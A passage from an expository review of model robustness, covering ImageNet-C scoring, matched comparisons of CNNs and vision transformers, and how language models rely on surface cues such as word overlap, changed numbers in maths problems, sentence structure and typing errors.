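Changing the training images usually altered the mistakes more than replacing convolution with attention did. This is good evidence that the errors come largely from cues in the data, and it fits the shared-features explanation of why adversarial perturbations transfer. BagNet is an exception, as the hypothesis predicts, because a network restricted to tiny patches can't learn every shortcut that the others can. The silhouette results fit less well, because the two versions of ResNet-50 agreed with each other almost as closely as ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did.

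### ImageNet-C and its score

Comparisons between architectures usually rely on ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 corruptions at five strengths each, making 75 versions. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, several kinds of blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. The rules forbid training on any of these versions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

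An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the score. For each corruption,

corruption error = sum of the network's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs from each of its five error rates before dividing.

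Corruption error and relative corruption error can give very different impressions. Suppose a newer network's error rates under one corruption are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and AlexNet's are 65, 75, 80, 85 and 95%. The newer network's corruption error is 300/400, or 75%, which looks like a clear improvement. But if the clean error rates are 25% and 45%, the increases over clean error add up to 175 points for both networks, and the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer network is better at recognising clean photographs, but corruption raises its error rate just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in practice, with relative robustness hardly changing from AlexNet to ResNet.

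ImageNet-C has no human scores. *SwordBench* (2026) left out the strongest corruption level because it often hides the object, so people would also make some of the errors that models make on ImageNet-C.

### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3 positions. A second layer combines neighbouring outputs, so each of its outputs depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and after n layers the region is 2n + 1 pixels wide. Networks also shrink the image between layers, which widens the region faster. Even so, they combine information from opposite corners only in late layers. The weights are the same for every image after training.

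A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a list of numbers. From each list, a self-attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each with m numbers. The share of attention that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √m)

and the new content of patch i is the sum of all the values, weighted by these shares. With only three patches and scaled products of 2, 0 and 1, the shares are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Any patch can draw on any other in the first layer, and the shares depend on the image.

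This flexibility could help when only part of a picture is damaged, because a patch can take information from undamaged patches. It could also give an attacker another thing to manipulate. We therefore can't tell from the mechanism alone which kind of network should be more robust.

### Adversarial attacks after matched training

Several early comparisons found transformers much more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons often paired a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights with a transformer with 86 million, and that the two had different training data, schedules or augmentation. They chose DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, and trained it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, with DeiT-S at 76.8% and ResNet-50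 at 76.9%.

Without adversarial training, both scored 0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The next table shows their accuracy after adversarial training with the same budget. GELU, the activation function transformers normally use, resembles ReLU but bends smoothly near zero, which makes the gradients more useful for adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered | 100 gradient steps | AutoAttack |
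|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with ResNet's training recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% | – |

Changing one function in ResNet-50 removed the whole gap of eight or nine points between the first and third rows, so that gap should not be credited to attention. The last row doesn't support crediting attention either, since the transformer was no more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 when trained in the same way.

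A fair comparison here requires a training recipe suited to each network, rather than identical training. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. The transformer's own training also failed, reaching only about 4% accuracy under a short attack, until Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually.

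The effect of training was even clearer under a second attack, which pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, and ResNet-50 had not. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix alone and 52.4% when a second kind of augmentation was added.

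### Distribution shift after matched training

Transformers kept an advantage on images that no attacker had altered. Bai and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, stylised photographs, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to recognise. They also tried distillation, training ResNet-50 to reproduce DeiT-S's answers.

| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C errors | Stylised |
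|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues label their ImageNet-C column mCE and report 57.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50, far below the 76.7 in the 2018 study of texture bias. The difference may be because they did not divide by AlexNet's errors, so their ImageNet-C figures are best compared only with each other.

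Their conclusion that the training recipe was not the key to the difference holds for ImageNet-A, where the best recipe closed only about a third of the gap. On ImageNet-C it closed more than half (5.6 of 9.9 points), and it did about as well on stylised photographs. The remaining advantage of DeiT-S also held for smaller networks and after 300 passes through the data. With the longer training, DeiT-S had a lower error score on ImageNet-C (42.8 against 45.8) than a ResNet-101 with twice its size and nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but its lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points.

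Bai and colleagues attributed the remaining difference to "self-attention-like architectures". To support this, they attached transformer layers to part of a small ResNet, and the hybrid did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and stylised photographs. But besides using attention, a transformer also cuts the image into patches at the start and has fewer activation and normalisation layers than a ResNet.

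*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) tested these other differences, training every network with the same 300-pass recipe. A ResNet with a more modern type of convolution matched DeiT-S on ordinary photographs but was still much less robust. The paper then cut the image into patches in the first layer, enlarged the grids of weights, and removed some activation and normalisation layers. These changes made purely convolutional networks at least as robust as the transformer. Attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness, though it may be one way to get it.

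### Results from 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* (2025) used synthetic distortions to test networks trained on web-scale data, which had probably never seen these distortions in training. The best networks matched or slightly exceeded human accuracy, and networks usually did better than people when the distortion covered parts of the image or changed its brightness. People still beat most networks on mosaic and "glitched" images, and beat all of them on the strongest version of a distortion made of vertical lines. Older networks such as ResNet remained far behind on the more complex distortions. Familiarity with the distortions is therefore a less convincing explanation for these results than for the 2021 ones.

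Web-scale training does not remove the problem with noise. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy averaged 25.7% over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, with 55.0% on brightened photographs and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. An average can hide large differences like this between corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested a version of DeiT-S that saves computation by reducing the number of patches as it processes an image. On a newer set of corruptions at full strength, it scored 69.4% under one kind of noise, 50.4% under another, and 18.7% on images with "inverse sparkles".

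Training against one corruption now carries over to others better than it did in 2018, but not reliably. *AR2* (2025) repaired convolutional networks for one ImageNet-C corruption at a time and tested them on the others. Robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 cases and fell in the other 72.

Architectures are still hard to compare fairly. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP trained on the same data. On driving scenes, the versions built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 had corruption errors 25% and 27% higher than the version built on a large transformer. The transformer is also much larger than the ResNets, so matching the training data removes only one of the differences Bai and colleagues objected to.

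Agreement with people has improved less than accuracy. In 2026, Wolff and colleagues tested a large CLIP transformer that was seven points more accurate than the smaller one from 2021, but its error consistency with people was still 0.28 without added blur.

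## Reworded problems: surface cues in language models

Text has no close counterpart to the budget ε, because the smallest possible change to a sentence is one character, while a photograph can change by less than a person can see. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A misspelling can replace a familiar word's single token with several unusual fragments, so a change that looks small to a reader may be large for the model.

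The number of changed characters is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. "The shop is now open" and "The shop is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" mean the same but share only two words. An experimenter can usually assume that the object in a photograph is still recognisable after a small change, but someone has to check that each change to a text preserves its meaning.

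The check depends on the kind of change. For typing errors, *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) allows one altered character in one ordinary word and excludes mathematical terms such as "even" and "prime". *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names in school mathematics problems or rewrites "60%" as "60 percent", and discards any problem that becomes ambiguous. Changes of layout need no check on meaning, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out, because every word and number stays in place. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, so the experimenter has to recalculate it. Added irrelevant sentences are the hardest to check, because a reader may reasonably think they matter.

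### When shared words give the wrong answer

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used a task called natural language inference. A network reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. One of their pairs was:

- The actor was paid by the judge.
- The actor paid the judge.

"The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, because the judge paid the actor. "The actor paid the judge" does follow from "The judge was paid by the actor", which also contains all its words. A network that answers "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second is wrong about the first pair and right about the second.

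McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, all with this complete overlap of words. In half of them, the second sentence followed from the first, so the overlap rule would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Kirichenko and colleagues also used. One was BERT, a transformer first trained on a much larger body of text.

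All four networks were almost always correct when the overlap rule gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs, but 0% on pairs in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

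The training data favored the rule. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs, so a network that ignores them loses almost no accuracy. As with the digits stacked on photographs, once an easy cue worked, training did little to make the network use a harder one. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT probably did represent the difference between subjects and objects, since it had done well on grammatical tests that require that distinction.

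Adding 30,000 similar sentence pairs to the training data nearly eliminated the problem in most networks. However, BERT may have replaced one rule with another. When the added pairs included many in which a passive first sentence didn't imply the second, but none in which it did, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind.

People also found the test difficult, but their mistakes had a different pattern. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants were about equally accurate where the overlap rule was right (75%) and where it was wrong (77%), so they were probably not using it. After reading a sentence such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", however, some people make the related mistake of saying that Jerry played the violin.

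This is strong evidence of a surface cue, because the networks failed in the way the overlap rule predicts. But the results come from 2019 networks trained for one task, not from today's much larger language models.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models solve mathematics problems or match them to problems seen in training. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways, which gave 5,000 problems that require the same steps as the originals. In another version, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

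They tested 25 models, each of which saw eight worked examples before every problem. The table shows the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
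| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from training instead of reasoning logically. They added that they wouldn't expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only names changed, but they didn't test any pupils.

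The evidence for a drop with new names and numbers is much weaker than it first appears. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original score rests on only 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them. Its standard error is

√(0.88 · 0.12 / 100) = 0.032

so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points on either side. Its score on the new problems, 82.1%, lies just within that margin. In separate tests of the 25 models, Ivanova and colleagues found that three did significantly worse on the new problems, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they tested groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

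Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as exact. In reply, they stood by their assumptions but conceded that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

The new problems may also have been harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured Phi-3.5-mini's error rate in addition and estimated that smaller numbers would raise its chance of getting all three steps of this problem right from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. People also forget to carry a digit or miscopy a number, so errors of this kind are not evidence that a model has matched a memorised pattern.

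Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and compared each original problem with its own variants. Results changed significantly for eight models. This is more than Ivanova and colleagues found, probably because matching the problems removes much of the variation in their difficulty. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. When they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight.

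Only two of the eight, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. They did significantly worse on the new problems when the worked examples had their standard wording, but not when the researchers reworded them. Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation, though they could not rule out an extreme sensitivity to format. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

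A model can avoid arithmetic errors by writing a short program and letting a computer run it. In the experiments of Długosz and colleagues, large numbers no longer had a significant effect when models did this. But in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which used the same benchmark, writing a program was the least robust of the methods tested. If the model has misunderstood the problem, running the program doesn't correct that error.

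### Clauses that should not matter

The statistical objections don't apply to the irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with them. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did require subtraction. If so, the models were following a surface regularity.

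Another explanation is that the clauses were ambiguous. A solver may assume that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) warns that adding irrelevant information can make a problem ambiguous. A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with irrelevant clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed.

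In one clause that failed, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. One that passed was about unpaid days off in a month the question didn't ask about. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the 2024 study. It fell by no more than two percentage points for any model when only the 117 passing clauses were used, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

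The 2024 version of GPT-4o also had no significant drop on the 117 problems, so the improvement came from the choice of clauses and not from newer models. The filter may have selected for easy clauses as well as clear ones, and the two models that judged the clauses often disagreed (one kept 12% and the other 36%). The forum post still shows that current models can ignore many irrelevant numbers, and that much of the apparent failure depends on how the clause is written.

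Ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2024. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview reduced every price by 10%, although the question clearly asks about the present. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored an extra clause. This didn't help Llama3-8b, and Phi-3 did slightly worse than without the examples. The examples should have reduced uncertainty about whether to use the extra information, so these small models probably had a further weakness.

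The table shows that stronger models were already less affected in 2024. The added clause lowered scores by 63 points for Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview, compared with their scores on problems with new names and numbers. Neither study gave the problems to people, so we don't know how much an ambiguous clause would lower a person's score.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

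Texts on one subject often use similar sentence structures, so a model could learn to recognise the subject from the grammar alone. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, built a training set in which this was possible. They took pairs such as a place and its country, or a book and its genre, from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure, a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

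The wording did not reveal the subject. A sentence about a country, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" to link a place to the country. The researchers wrote some sentences for each structure by hand, then generated more with a language model and checked them. They further trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on the full set of 21,606 examples.

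They then asked the models to complete facts in five kinds of prompt. They illustrate the kinds with the question "Where is Paris located?":

- **Exact:** the wording used in training.
- **Synonyms:** "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- **Antonyms:** "Where is Paris undefined?" has the same structure but a different meaning.
- **Random words:** "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" also keeps the parts of speech but makes no sense.
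- **Paraphrase:** "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the structure.

They also put each fact into a sentence structure meant for another kind of fact, for example a place and its country into a sentence about genres. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models gave the expected name.

| Model and sentence structure | Exact | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
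|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, own structure | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1 billion weights, another structure | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 13 billion weights, own structure | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| 13 billion weights, another structure | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

Substituting antonyms hardly lowered accuracy, so the models made little use of what the sentence said about the two names. Using another fact's sentence structure cut accuracy by about half. The largest model handled paraphrases of a fact's own sentence much better than the smaller models did, but its size did not help when the structure changed.

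Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had linked sentence structure to subject matter, and that this link can override meaning. The test with random words limits that conclusion, because accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% even though the parts of speech stayed in the same order. So grammar alone was not enough, and the models must also have used some of the words or the fluency of the sentence.

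The training set also made the structure unusually important. A film has an "association" with both its director and its genre, so when the wording is that neutral, only the structure indicates which answer is wanted. A model that used the structure was following the best evidence available, and a person would also have trouble knowing which answer to give. The experiment shows that models can learn this cue when the data offer little else, but not how strongly they learn it from ordinary text.

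To test models already in use, Shaib and colleagues took tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. For each model, they counted the templates it answered correctly as familiar and those it got wrong as unfamiliar, then reworded both groups. When judging the mood of short messages reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o was 69% and 36% accurate, and Llama-4-Maverick was 33% accurate on both.

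This way of sorting creates part of the difference. A model that is unreliable for any reason will tend to do better on rewordings of prompts it answered correctly than on rewordings of prompts it got wrong. OLMo-2-7B also scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words on familiar templates. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on sentence structure should score high on both, so the pattern looks more like reliance on particular words. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on this task are all multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests it was tested on very few prompts.

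Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also report that adding a sentence structure from an unrelated task changed how often OLMo-2-7B refused harmful requests, so sentence structure could affect safety as well as accuracy.

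### Typing errors and paraphrases in 2026

Current models are still sensitive to typing errors. In *Brittlebench* (2026), misspellings and changes in spacing consistently lowered accuracy, by several points even in the largest models tested. Leading commercial models were more accurate overall than models with public weights, but their accuracy fell by about as much.

These errors are weaker evidence of a surface cue than the failures on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues could predict the wrong answer from the rule they suspected, but a misspelling doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. Like random noise on a photograph, it can lower accuracy without revealing which cue the model used. Natural-looking typing errors written by a model may also affect models differently from errors made by fixed rules, so *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such changes, separates the two.

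In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases written by language models lowered accuracy less, and sometimes raised it for models with public weights. One possible reason is that machine paraphrases replace unusual wording with standard wording, which is easier for another model to process. If so, these paraphrases are a mild test of how models handle the variety of human writing.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used machine paraphrases to check whether rewording prompts changed models' choices, such as whether to protect a dog or a watercolour from the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewordings were kept. Four models showed no statistically reliable change, though the paper cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect. Wording made more difference in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which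 covered five chat models and 120 tasks. Adapting a prompt's vocabulary or grammar to the task significantly improved many models' results.

An average can also hide the effect of the worst wording, just as random noise can miss a nearby adversarial perturbation. If each paraphrase of a question has an independent 5% chance of producing an error, the chance that at least one of five does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

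*Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates paraphrases to expose such failures and measures how often at least one of five paraphrases turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the paraphrases that caused errors were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so length and complexity don't explain the failures.
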